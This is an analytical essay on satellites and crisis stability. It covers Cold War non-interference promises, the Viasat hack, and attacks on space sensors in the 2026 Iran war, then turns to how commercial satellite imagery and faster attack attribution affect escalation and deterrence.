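During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in several treaties not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors each country used to check the other's compliance. The promise first appeared in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and in an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Both sides also promised not to obstruct verification through deliberate concealment.

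The promise protected only sensors that were checking compliance with the treaty in question and operating in line with international law. The treaties did not list which satellites qualified, and the United States did not publicly admit until 1978 that it had photographic reconnaissance satellites. Communications and navigation satellites had no clear protection. The promise did not ban anti-satellite weapons either, and the Soviet Union resumed testing them in 1976.

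| Agreement containing the promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Ended in 2002, after the United States withdrew |
| Interim agreement on missile launchers, 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Appears to remain in force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | Appears to remain in force |
| SALT II, on long-range nuclear weapons, 1979 | Never entered into force |

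Later treaties repeated the promise, but New START, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two surviving treaties cover underground nuclear explosions and still oblige the United States and Russia not to interfere with the means of checking those explosions. That is a weak basis for protecting every reconnaissance satellite. China never made such a promise to either country.

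A less famous agreement from 1971 deals more directly with misreading. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if they saw signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date. A similar arrangement for conventional crises would at least give a government that had lost contact with its satellites an agreed reason to call its rival.

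Swope thinks people now try things they would not have dared to during the Cold War, when interfering with a satellite might have seemed like a step toward nuclear war. He disagrees with Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, about whether to restore the old limits. Samson wants countries to agree on what counts as irresponsible behavior, and cites the treaty promises as a precedent. Swope doubts that the Pentagon would agree to put some satellites off limits, because doing so might imply that the others were fair targets.

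### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

The clearest case of a counterspace attack at the start of a war is the 24 February 2022 hack of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access system, then sent commands that overwrote data in tens of thousands of customers' modems. The attack did not damage the satellite itself.

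The British government said the Viasat hack came an hour before the invasion. Viasat first noticed hostile traffic at 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time, and many modems across Europe dropped off the network from about 6:15, when Russian missiles were already hitting Ukraine. The hack therefore gave Ukraine almost no extra warning. It struck Ukrainian communications, not the sensors that had revealed the build-up, and was part of a war Moscow had already decided to fight.

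The damage spread beyond Ukraine to customers in Poland, Germany, France, Britain and the Czech Republic, and operators lost remote control of 5,800 German wind turbines, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. But the conflict did not widen. Britain, the United States and the European Union publicly blamed Russia eleven weeks later, and The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the investigation led to sanctions. Several factors probably helped prevent escalation: nobody is known to have died, the modems could be repaired or replaced, and NATO governments badly wanted to stay out of the war. An accidental blackout of the same size might have been more dangerous if it had involved two countries already close to fighting.

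### Russian threats to commercial satellites

In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike." He was referring to American and allied commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Russia says West's commercial satellites could be targets* (2022). Four years later there was no public report that Russia had destroyed one, though it had jammed them and, more recently, followed them.

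ICEYE, a Finnish company, gives Ukraine radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. Russia launched a group of military satellites in April 2026, and by late May four of them had moved into the same orbital plane as an ICEYE satellite. When ICEYE changed its satellite's orbit, the Russian satellites maneuvered again, according to h.ua's *Російські супутники переслідували апарат ICEYE* (2026). Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports that on 18 October a Russian satellite came closer to an ICEYE satellite than ever before. American officials called a Russian approach to a satellite serving Ukraine "deliberately reckless," according to Eckel's *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*.

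So far the result has been more satellites and no fighting. Germany is developing satellites to inspect others, and has ordered dozens of radar satellites from ICEYE and a German partner to watch NATO's eastern flank. But Major General Michael Traut, who commands Germany's space forces, warned that Russia could use gray-zone tactics (hostile actions kept below open war) against large satellite networks such as SpaceX's Starlink internet service. He imagined a Russian satellite blowing itself up in Starlink's orbit. Moscow could call that an accident, and Western governments would have to decide whether to believe it.

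Russian officials' statements are a poor guide to what Russia will do. IBTimes UK's *Kremlin Starlink Threat* (2026) reports that the former president Dmitry Medvedev warned of a "space war" in October 2026, after Ukraine asked Washington to sanction organizations linked to a planned Russian satellite network. Expensive maneuvers are better evidence that a state is interested in attacking satellites, though a state that only wanted to intimidate ICEYE might carry out the same maneuvers.

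### Radars and ground stations in the Iran war

Both sides in the 2026 Iran war attacked sensors early. An Associated Press investigation, published in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), used satellite images and interviews with four regional officials to reconstruct Iran's strikes on American bases. Iran hit radar sites in Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Jordan in the first two days, and aircraft, warehouses and troop housing later. The version in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) includes aircraft hangars among the first targets, so Iran may have concentrated on sensors less strictly than Ynet's headline implies.

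Iran also destroyed satellite communications terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. The article says disruption to satellite navigation affected 1,100 ships near the Strait of Hormuz between 28 February and 30 April, and that connections to Starlink in the region fell by up to 80 percent. Iran probably could not jam signals from space and relied on transmitters on the ground.

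The United States and Israel attacked Iran's links to its satellites. The Spectator lists three ground stations among the primary targets, including the Mahdasht center, which controlled Iranian satellites and processed their images. On 8 March Israel said it had struck the Revolutionary Guards' space headquarters, which it described as the command center for Khayyam, Iran's only high-resolution imaging satellite (AFP, *Israel military says struck Iran Guards 'space force' HQ*, 2026). On 16 March Israel said it had destroyed a site where Iran was developing ways to attack satellites.

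None of these attacks started the war. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack that had already killed its supreme leader, and nobody had to wonder whether something worse would follow. Iran's attacks show what a state targets once it is fighting, and are only indirect evidence of what it would do in a crisis. The American and Israeli strikes fit the theory more closely, because those two countries chose when the war would begin and the ground stations were among their first targets.

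It is harder to tell whether the attacks widened the war. By the end of August, Iran and its allies had hit 26 sites with American equipment in eight countries. Most of those countries had not attacked Iran, but Iran would probably have struck the American bases there even if they had held no radars. The attacks on space infrastructure did bring in new targets. On 9 March a missile hit a ground station in Israel owned by SES, a Luxembourg company. Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, said the station served the Israeli army. SES confirmed that a missile had "targeted and struck" the site (Rainbow, 2026, *Missile strike hits SES teleport in Israel*). Forrester (2026), in *SES teleport hit by missile strike*, describes it as destroyed, but Israeli censors restricted news of the damage, so its extent is uncertain.

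After the United States claimed on 5 March to have destroyed Iran's military space capabilities, Iran warned countries hosting ground stations that transmitted what it called anti-Iranian terrorist networks. Hackers who wanted Gulf space organizations to stop cooperating with Israel claimed to have attacked the United Arab Emirates' space agency and the Saudi satellite operator Arabsat. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) says it is unclear whether these attacks happened. Luxembourg did not enter the war over the SES station, and no country is known to have entered it over the jamming of neutral ships.

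### Could an attack on satellites start a war?

Attacking sensors is clearly attractive to a state that has already chosen war, but it is less clear that vulnerable sensors give a state a reason to choose war.

Forrest Morgan, a political scientist at RAND, argued in *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* (2010) that American forces depended so heavily on satellites, and the satellites were so easy to attack, that an enemy in a crisis could see a large benefit in striking them first. He favored reducing that benefit, for example by spreading the satellites' work over more systems.

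Suppose state A depends heavily on satellites and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against state B if both sides keep theirs. Losing its satellites would lower A's chance by 0.2, while B's chance would fall by only 0.05 if B lost its own. If both sides lose their satellites, A's chance is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. B therefore wants any war to include attacks on satellites, but it gains the same amount whether it attacks them first or second. B has a reason to go first only if its attack stops A from retaliating or catches A's forces unprepared. Jammers and anti-satellite missiles are mostly on the ground, so a state that has lost its satellites can often still attack its rival's. The danger therefore comes mainly from the use of satellite attacks to support a surprise attack on the ground.

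Each side might also believe that a large war was unavoidable and want to strike the other's satellites before losing its own. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says that the Chinese military probably sees counterspace operations as a way to deter and counter American intervention in a regional conflict. Kari Bingen, who directs CSIS's work on space, said that eroding the other side's space capabilities is now "an early objective" for every side. She added that American forces in the Pacific depend on satellites because of the distances, and that China's dependence is growing too. Greater Chinese dependence would make an exchange of attacks in space more damaging for Beijing, but it would also give Washington more to gain by striking first.

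War games have not settled whether a crisis would begin with attacks on satellites and sensors. The US military has simulated conflicts in space in its Schriever games since 2001, but most of the results are classified. The CSIS crisis game did not vary how vulnerable either side's satellites were.

States' restraint so far gives some reason for reassurance. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites. Four of them (the United States, Russia, China and India) have tested weapons that destroy satellites, but up to the end of February 2026 countries at war had used only non-destructive methods. Past tests produced 6,904 pieces of debris large enough to track, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit. Samson thinks states have been deterred from destroying satellites in war because they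 could ruin an environment they need themselves. This risk is less of a deterrent to a state with little to lose. Swope worries most about Russia for this reason, and Samson notes that Russia is reportedly working on a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

### Do large constellations remove the temptation?

The most common reply to these worries is that satellites are becoming too numerous to be worth attacking. Suppose a state watches a border with four satellites, each of which passes over twice a day. The state sees the border every 3 hours on average. If a rival disables three of the satellites, that becomes every 12 hours, which may be long enough to move an armored column. With 100 satellites, the state sees the border about every 7 minutes, and losing three makes almost no difference. The rival would have to disable 99 to produce the same 12-hour gap.

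This argument is strong for attacks that disable satellites one at a time, but much weaker for attacks on something the satellites share. Intruders disabled KA-SAT's modems from one part of the network that could send commands to all of them. In the Iran war, Starlink's thousands of satellites did not prevent severe disruption on the ground. In January, before the war, Iran had cut off many Starlink users by feeding their terminals false positions, but a fix followed quickly. Constellations run by companies that can rewrite their software in days may therefore be better at recovering from an attack than at withstanding it.

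More satellites also need more ground antennas. Ourahli (2026), in *The Earth–Space Interface*, points out that constellations in low orbit rely on hundreds of ground stations, so they become less vulnerable in space but more exposed on the ground. Losing one station should have little effect on the constellation, but it matters to the country where the station stands, and one station can serve several states.

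Iran benefited from the same kind of redundancy despite having few satellites of its own. Samson argued that the United States had not achieved "space superiority" over Iran, because Iran could still get images from Russia and China. Duveiller (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, cites reports that Iran used a Chinese-built commercial satellite to target American bases. A Chinese company's ground stations reportedly controlled the satellite, but the company denied knowing about the targeting. Swope said someone might have been operating the satellite from a laptop almost anywhere. The United States would have had to attack Chinese or Russian property to cut off Iran's supply of images by force. It imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies instead.

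That choice kept the war from spreading, and it suggests that outside suppliers can make a blinding attack pointless without being attacked. But Iran was a much weaker opponent, and the extra images it received did not put the United States at risk of losing. A government losing a war because of a neutral country's satellites would find restraint harder. Bingen asked why such satellites should be treated differently from enemy aircraft, which American forces would never allow to fly over a war zone unchallenged.

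Private attackers add to the problem because they may not know who they are attacking. After ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine, a Russian hacker group called for attacks on the company but published information about the European Space Agency, a separate organization.

Sensors that do not depend on space may do more than additional satellites to reassure a state whose satellites have gone silent. In the earlier example, that silence raised the estimated chance of attack to 57 percent. Suppose the state also has ground radars, drones and human sources that would detect 80 percent of preparations, with a false alarm in 2 percent of other weeks. If these show nothing unusual, the estimate falls to 21 percent, well below the level at which Schelling's leaders would strike first. This only helps if the backup survives. In the first days of the Iran war, Iran hit both radars and satellite terminals.

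## What happens to crisis diplomacy when commercial satellites expose military moves?

Companies own many of the satellites that photograph a crisis, and they sell to newspapers and researchers as well as armed forces. Software can now label every aircraft on an airfield in these pictures, so even a small company that owns no satellites can publish a navy's movements. Governments therefore have less control over what their own citizens and their rivals learn during a crisis. That makes it easier to catch a government lying, but leaders have sometimes settled disputes by hiding information from the public.

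### Why secrecy can help settle a crisis

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs can make threats more believable, because a leader who expects voters to punish a bluff is less likely to bluff. But they also make it harder for either leader to back down once both have committed themselves.

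In the earlier bargaining example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would leave each side 0.1 worse off. Suppose a newspaper then publishes satellite images of the two armies facing each other, and compromising would now hurt a leader politically at home in a way that fighting would not.

| Price of compromising | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Settlements both prefer to war |
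|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the dispute is private | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.05 for each leader | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.12 for each leader | 0.62 | 0.58 | none |
| 0.12 for A's leader only | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.62 to 0.7 |

No settlement is possible if the two leaders' prices add up to more than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here. In the last row, A's leader gets better terms because B knows he cannot accept less than 0.62. A leader may therefore welcome exposure or even arrange it, but if both do, they end up in the third row.

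Leaders who back down from a public threat may usually suffer little political harm at home. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't back down, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent.

The Cuban missile crisis ended partly through a secret trade. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Commercial satellites would have done little to endanger this deal, because their images would have shown only the missiles' removal, which Washington publicly explained as the retirement of obsolete weapons.

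Commercial satellites could have done more harm at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos point out in Good Authority that control of the pictures helped Washington keep the crisis secret for the first few days, even during an election campaign. If a newspaper had published pictures of the missile sites on the first day, Kennedy would have faced public demands for action while he was still leaning toward an air strike.

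Secrecy can help keep a war limited even when both governments know the secret. Soviet pilots fought Americans in the Korean War, although Moscow had good reason to assume that Washington would find out. Washington did find out but said nothing until it declassified the records about half a century later, according to a review in Lawfare. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, explains such cases by comparing war to a theater in which governments keep some of the fighting "backstage" so that their publics do not push them into a larger war.

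Secrecy protects leaders from hawkish opinion at home. It can also reassure the other side, because hiding an intervention signals an intent to keep it limited, as H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains. The rival has a similar reason to keep quiet. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, finds the case studies persuasive and notes that the theory applies to limited wars, in which the outside powers hold back some of their strength. In the book's *Conclusion*, its author, Carson, extends the argument to Iran's covert supply of weapons during the American occupation of Iraq, but treats these findings as preliminary.

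Carson's cases show that governments believed publicity was dangerous. They are weaker evidence that publicity would have caused a wider war, because nobody tried it in Korea. Satellites also expose some secrets better than others. In Korea, they could have photographed the jets, which carried Chinese or North Korean markings, but they could not have shown the pilots' nationality.

### Do commercial images change minds?

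Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments in *Private Eyes in the Sky* to test whether a private company's pictures can affect public support for leaders and their policies. They surveyed 2,067 Americans in January 2020, according to Lin-Greenberg's lecture slides, *Information Disclosure*. The sample overrepresented veterans and underrepresented Hispanic and higher-income people.

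In one experiment, participants read that the president had announced that a rival country was speeding up its nuclear program and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. Some then read that satellite images confirmed the president's statement, and others read that images contradicted it. The images came from the CIA, the satellite company Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The other experiment tested images that revealed something no government had acknowledged.

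Commercial images shifted opinion, and they strengthened or weakened the effect of government information depending on what they showed. The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Participants considered American intelligence agencies more capable than commercial companies (3.77 versus 3.29 on a five-point scale) but also more politicized (3.16 versus 2.89 on a four-point scale). This may help explain how a company with less expertise than the CIA can influence people.

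The researchers expected revelations to increase support for assertive policies. In Good Authority, they wrote more broadly that images can create pressure for or against confrontation. A president who has exaggerated a threat, for example, may lose support for acting on it. But an opinion about an imaginary rival is very different from a leader's decision in a real crisis, and Americans might react differently if a Chinese company published pictures of American ships.

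Real cases suggest that exposure often does not lead to escalation. In 2021 private analysts used Planet images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China, and the US command in charge of nuclear weapons all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos think Washington had probably known about the silos for some time and may have kept quiet partly to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line. No crisis followed, but silos take years to build, so nobody had a reason to act immediately.

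In February 2019, India carried out an air strike near Balakot in Pakistan. India said it had killed a very large number of militants, and Pakistan said the bombs had missed. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet, captured the pilot and returned him on 1 March, and both governments could claim success to their publics. A few days later, Reuters published satellite images from Planet that showed the buildings at the site still standing, but India did not attack again to make good on its claim.

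The Balakot images appeared when the crisis was already easing, but in January 2020 satellite images came out much sooner. Within a day of Iran's missile attack on an American air base in Iraq, NPR had published Planet images of at least five damaged structures. President Trump had already said that no Americans were hurt, and he did not retaliate. More than 100 soldiers turned out to have brain injuries, which satellites could not have shown. Trump could still back down after the damage to buildings was publicized, but he might not have been able to if the publicity had been about deaths.

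### Pictures of American forces before the Iran war

In late February 2026, as the United States gathered forces for a possible attack on Iran, a Chinese company called MizarVision began posting labelled satellite images of those forces online. The company uses AI to find and classify military equipment in other companies' images, and owns no satellites itself. Its first post on X was on 24 February, according to FlightGlobal.

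On 26 February MizarVision posted images of one American aircraft carrier that had left Crete and another meeting a supply ship off Oman. The next day it reported 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base, seven parked and four on the runway. The United States and Israel attacked about 24 hours later. On 28 February the company posted the positions of the Patriot air defense batteries around al-Udeid, the largest American base in the region. It also used flight-tracking software to follow a patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the area where the second carrier was operating.

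The source of the pictures is disputed. Chinese satellites may have supplied some, but a group of Chinese scholars and former officers said most came from American and European companies. Vantor, one of the largest American suppliers, said it did not sell to Chinese customers. Planet said it had checked and found that the wartime images did not come from its satellites, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

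Commercial satellite images let anyone see that the United States was ready to attack Iran, but they did not show when it would. The attack still surprised Iran's leaders, who met above ground that morning. Washington may have wanted Iran to see the carriers while the two countries' envoys were still talking.

After the war began, Iran hit several of the sites MizarVision had shown. The company kept posting images, and Asia Times reports that they showed the damage at al-Udeid and the new positions of missile defenses in Jordan. Iran could use such images to see which targets it still needed to hit. In the first days of the war, FlightGlobal wrote that it was unclear whether Iran had used MizarVision's images. By July, *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) had cited reports that US intelligence believed Iranian forces had used them to identify targets.

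Even if that is true, it is hard to say how much the images added. Iran had studied the large American bases for years, and the Washington Post reported that Russia was also giving it targeting information. In its *Fact Sheet* on the sanctions, the State Department accuses MizarVision of publishing open-source images of American military activity, but accuses another Chinese firm, The Earth Eye, of providing imagery to Iran. A third company, Chang Guang, collected images of American and allied bases to support Iranian requests, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. If Iran could order its own images, it would have needed the public posts much less.

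MizarVision also had reason to exaggerate. It claims to have tracked the American build-up before the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president "months in advance," yet the operation surprised Beijing. A company that publishes every build-up can later claim to have foreseen any operation that follows one.

### Withholding the images

Less than two weeks into the war, Vantor and Planet began to limit or delay their images of the region. Planet said it was responding to a request from the US government, while Vantor said it was following its own policies. The US government is the biggest customer of both companies. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that Planet told its customers on 4 April that it would withhold the images indefinitely. The policy covered images taken after 8 March.

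A short delay in releasing satellite images can protect forces that move. Suppose a missile launcher moves at random times, once a day on average, and does not return to the same place. The chance that a picture still shows its current position is 96 percent after an hour, 37 percent after a day, and 5 percent after three days. Withholding the picture for another month would hardly make the launcher safer, but it would stop outsiders from checking what had happened while the answer still mattered.

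The calculation does not help anything that stays in one place. At a base in Saudi Arabia, Iran destroyed an E-3, a radar and command aircraft, that American crews had repeatedly parked at the same spot on an unprotected taxiway. MizarVision had shown seven E-3s there before the war, but an old picture from almost any source would have given Iran the same information. Moving the aircraft would have protected it better than hiding the pictures.

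### The Washington Post's damage count

On 6 May the Washington Post reported that Iran had damaged or destroyed at least 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the U.S. government had acknowledged. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the full investigation as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026).

The reporters could not buy recent high-resolution American images, so they began with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. They verified 109 by comparing them with less detailed images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites and, where available, images from Planet. They excluded the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had altered any of the images. Their own search of Planet's images added 10 structures, so about 96 percent of the items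 in the count appeared in images Iran had chosen to release.

Iranian media had little reason to publish pictures of misses, so the images are good evidence of what Iran hit but much weaker evidence of how often it hit its targets. This weakens the conclusion of Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, that the attacks were precise because there were no random craters from missiles that had missed.

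The count probably understates the damage, because it stopped at 14 April and recorded only one structure wherever the reporters lacked a high-resolution image. But it may overstate the military harm. Cancian noted that American forces could have let missiles hit unimportant buildings to save interceptors, or made empty parts of a base look occupied. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but would not give details.

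The American restrictions did not hide the damage to the bases from Iran, which had detailed pictures of them after its attacks. But the American public and the countries that hosted the bases had to rely on the pictures Iran chose to release to learn about the damage. The restrictions may still have been useful, since a picture of a ruined hangar may be several days old, and Iran might have wanted fresher images of launchers.

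### Restrictions and sanctions after May

On 8 May the United States sanctioned the Chinese companies. Trump visited Beijing the following week (Steptoe, 2026). Publicity about Chinese help for Iran did not stop the meeting, perhaps because both governments could treat the help as the work of private firms. This resembles the cooperation Carson describes, except that everyone knew about the images and only the Chinese state's part in them was unclear. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that this puts Washington at a disadvantage, because Beijing can benefit from such companies and still deny responsibility for them.

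Planet restored images of the Middle East in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, Kelevitch (2026) writes that by 13 July the European Union had shown it would also delay imagery of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. This extended control further than asking American companies had, because European satellites had provided the independent check on Iran's pictures in May.

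In November, a New York Times opinion piece again criticized the restrictions. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) presents the piece as revealing new pressure on the companies. However, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes limits that had lasted for much of the year and reports that Planet had only partly restored access. The newer development was the House Intelligence Committee's request for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

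The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, so protecting American troops is less likely to be their only purpose. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted the limits worked. He said when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, an enemy can still buy the images it needs, while journalists and aid groups that relied on American companies lose a source they trust.

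### Allies, missiles and false readings

Exposure seems most useful to diplomacy when a government wants to show others what a rival is doing. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington used commercial satellite images to support its warnings, since publishing its own would have revealed how good its spy satellites were. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) credits commercial imagery with helping to build public support for Ukraine and counter Russian misinformation. The paper bases this on judgment rather than measurement, and the invasion itself did far more to win Ukraine support. But allies could check the images for themselves, which they usually cannot do with an intelligence report.

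Ukraine also asked satellite companies for real-time images to help its army fight. The same image can therefore serve as public evidence and help target a missile. Villanueva proposes judging a service by what it does, including whether it is tailored to a war, how closely it is tied to military operations and what the company knows about its use. An old image of a destroyed hospital would count as evidence, while a recent, labelled image of an air defense battery would be closer to military intelligence.

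This distinction matters for escalation because a satellite or ground station can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Two governments could easily disagree about whether a company's equipment met this test. A 1907 convention gives neutral countries some protection, since it does not require them to stop warring states from using private telegraph and telephone lines. But Villanueva thinks the comparison with satellites is weak, because a telegraph company only carried messages, while an imagery company may produce the intelligence itself.

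Public tracking also gives governments a new way to mislead people. In June 2025, when American B-2 bombers flew east to attack Iran's nuclear sites, the Pentagon sent others west over the Pacific to fool anyone following them on flight-tracking software. A government that relied on public trackers could have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data. Companies can mislead people too. In March 2026 the Chinese firm Jing'an Technology released what it said was a recording of communications between two B-2s during the attack on Iran, then deleted it. American officials doubted that the firm could intercept such communications. During a crisis, a claim like that could alarm a government that couldn't check it.

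The evidence that commercial images expose official falsehoods is stronger than the evidence that they force leaders to fight. The Post's count corrected the public record, and the Balakot images cast doubt on India's claim, but there is no evidence in either case that the pictures forced a leader to escalate. The evidence that commercial images guided Iranian missiles is of intermediate strength, because US intelligence reportedly believes they did, but Iran had other sources. Compromises that leaders never attempted because they feared exposure are hard to observe, so the harm to private bargaining may be larger than these cases suggest.

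Washington will probably find it harder to withhold images in future crises. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites, built with the Finnish company ICEYE, that can capture details as small as 25 centimeters. Pakistan launched five imaging satellites in the 16 months to April 2026, and in August Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement with Pakistan and Turkey, which both have military imaging satellites. Kelevitch argues that these countries have only exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on other suppliers, such as Finland for satellites and China for launches. Even so, Washington would need several more governments to cooperate in order to hide a military move, and some would have little reason to do so.

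## Does faster attribution deter covert and gray-zone attacks?

Satellite images can expose an army gathering in the open, but a government that cuts an undersea cable or hacks a power company tries to hide its role. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and convincing others of it. If AI makes attribution faster, governments may hold back from gray-zone attacks because they expect to be punished. But faster attribution could also lead governments to punish the wrong country, or push leaders to respond to an attack they would rather have ignored.

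### From a broken cable to a guilty government

Investigators have to notice the attack, link it to particular people or equipment, link those people to a government, and prove all this without revealing secret sources.

| Step | A cut cable | A hacked network | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | The operator loses the signal | The victim may see nothing for months | Picking out unusual behavior by ships or computers |
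| Link it to people or equipment | Ship tracks, marks on the seabed, a damaged anchor | Servers, code, the hackers' working hours | Comparing thousands of tracks or samples of code |
| Link them to a government | Orders, payments, intercepted calls | The same | Searching these records, if somebody has collected them |
| Prove it | A seized ship, evidence in court | Technical data that outsiders can test | Rebuilding the case from public data |

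Governments have made serious mistakes at the first two steps. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the Stuxnet computer worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or a saboteur at home. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, American officials found intruders in military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the officials at first blamed Iraq. Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

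AI should help most with noticing an attack and identifying the people or equipment behind it, because software is good at matching patterns in large amounts of data. But that may not improve the whole process much. Suppose a victim has a 90 percent chance of noticing an attack, then an 80 percent chance of identifying the people or equipment, a 40 percent chance of linking them to a government and a 60 percent chance of proving it in public. All four steps would succeed 17 percent of the time. Making the first two certain would raise this to 24 percent, while improving only the third from 40 to 60 percent would raise it to 26 percent. A government can skip the last step if it plans to retaliate in secret, but not if it wants its allies to join in sanctions.

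### The cost of blaming the innocent

Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 if punished. The threat of punishment deters it only if the chance of punishment when guilty exceeds the chance when innocent by more than 10/40, or 0.25. Punishing slightly more than a quarter of attacks would be enough if the government expected no punishment when innocent, but it has less to lose by attacking if it expects that it might be punished anyway.

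| Chance of punishment if guilty | Chance if innocent | Extra punishment expected from attacking | Does it exceed the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Yes |

In the third row, the victim uses AI to name culprits faster and acts on weaker evidence. It punishes more of the guilty than in the first row, but deterrence fails because the victim also punishes the innocent so often. In the last row, the victim catches no more attackers than in the first, but it is much better at recognizing accidents and false leads. Software that shows a cable broke by accident can therefore strengthen deterrence too.

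Baliga and colleagues derive this condition for any number of kinds of evidence. If punishment costs 1, government *i* attacks only when its gain is greater than

Σ<sub>s</sub> (π<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> − π<sub>0</sub><sup>s</sup>) × *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup>

Here π<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> is the chance that the victim sees evidence *s* if *i* attacks, π<sub>0</sub><sup>s</sup> is the chance that it sees the same evidence if nobody attacks, and *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> is the chance that it then retaliates against *i*. Evidence that is equally likely with or without an attack adds nothing to the sum, however likely the victim is to retaliate after seeing it.

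### When better detection makes deterrence worse

The model has one victim and several possible attackers. The victim sees imperfect evidence, estimates who is guilty, and retaliates only if it is sure enough, because hitting the wrong target would leave it worse off. If one attacker strikes more often, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack without being punished.

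One of the model's examples shows how better detection can backfire. Iran is the victim. Either Israel has an opportunity to attack, Saudi Arabia does, or neither does, and the three cases are equally likely. Israel attacks 80 percent of the time when it has an opportunity, and Saudi Arabia 50 percent. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it notices look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi ones, while the other half look Saudi. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked, so it retaliates in both cases.

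Now suppose Iran learns to notice every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi then has only a 38 percent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. That lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel then also starts attacking whenever it can.

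Looking for more certain proof can also backfire. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only some of their attacks. It will retaliate whenever it finds the code. But when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and the code isn't found, the United States will be more inclined to suspect a false alarm. In the model's example, North Korea then attacks at 33 percent of its opportunities, up from 25 percent.

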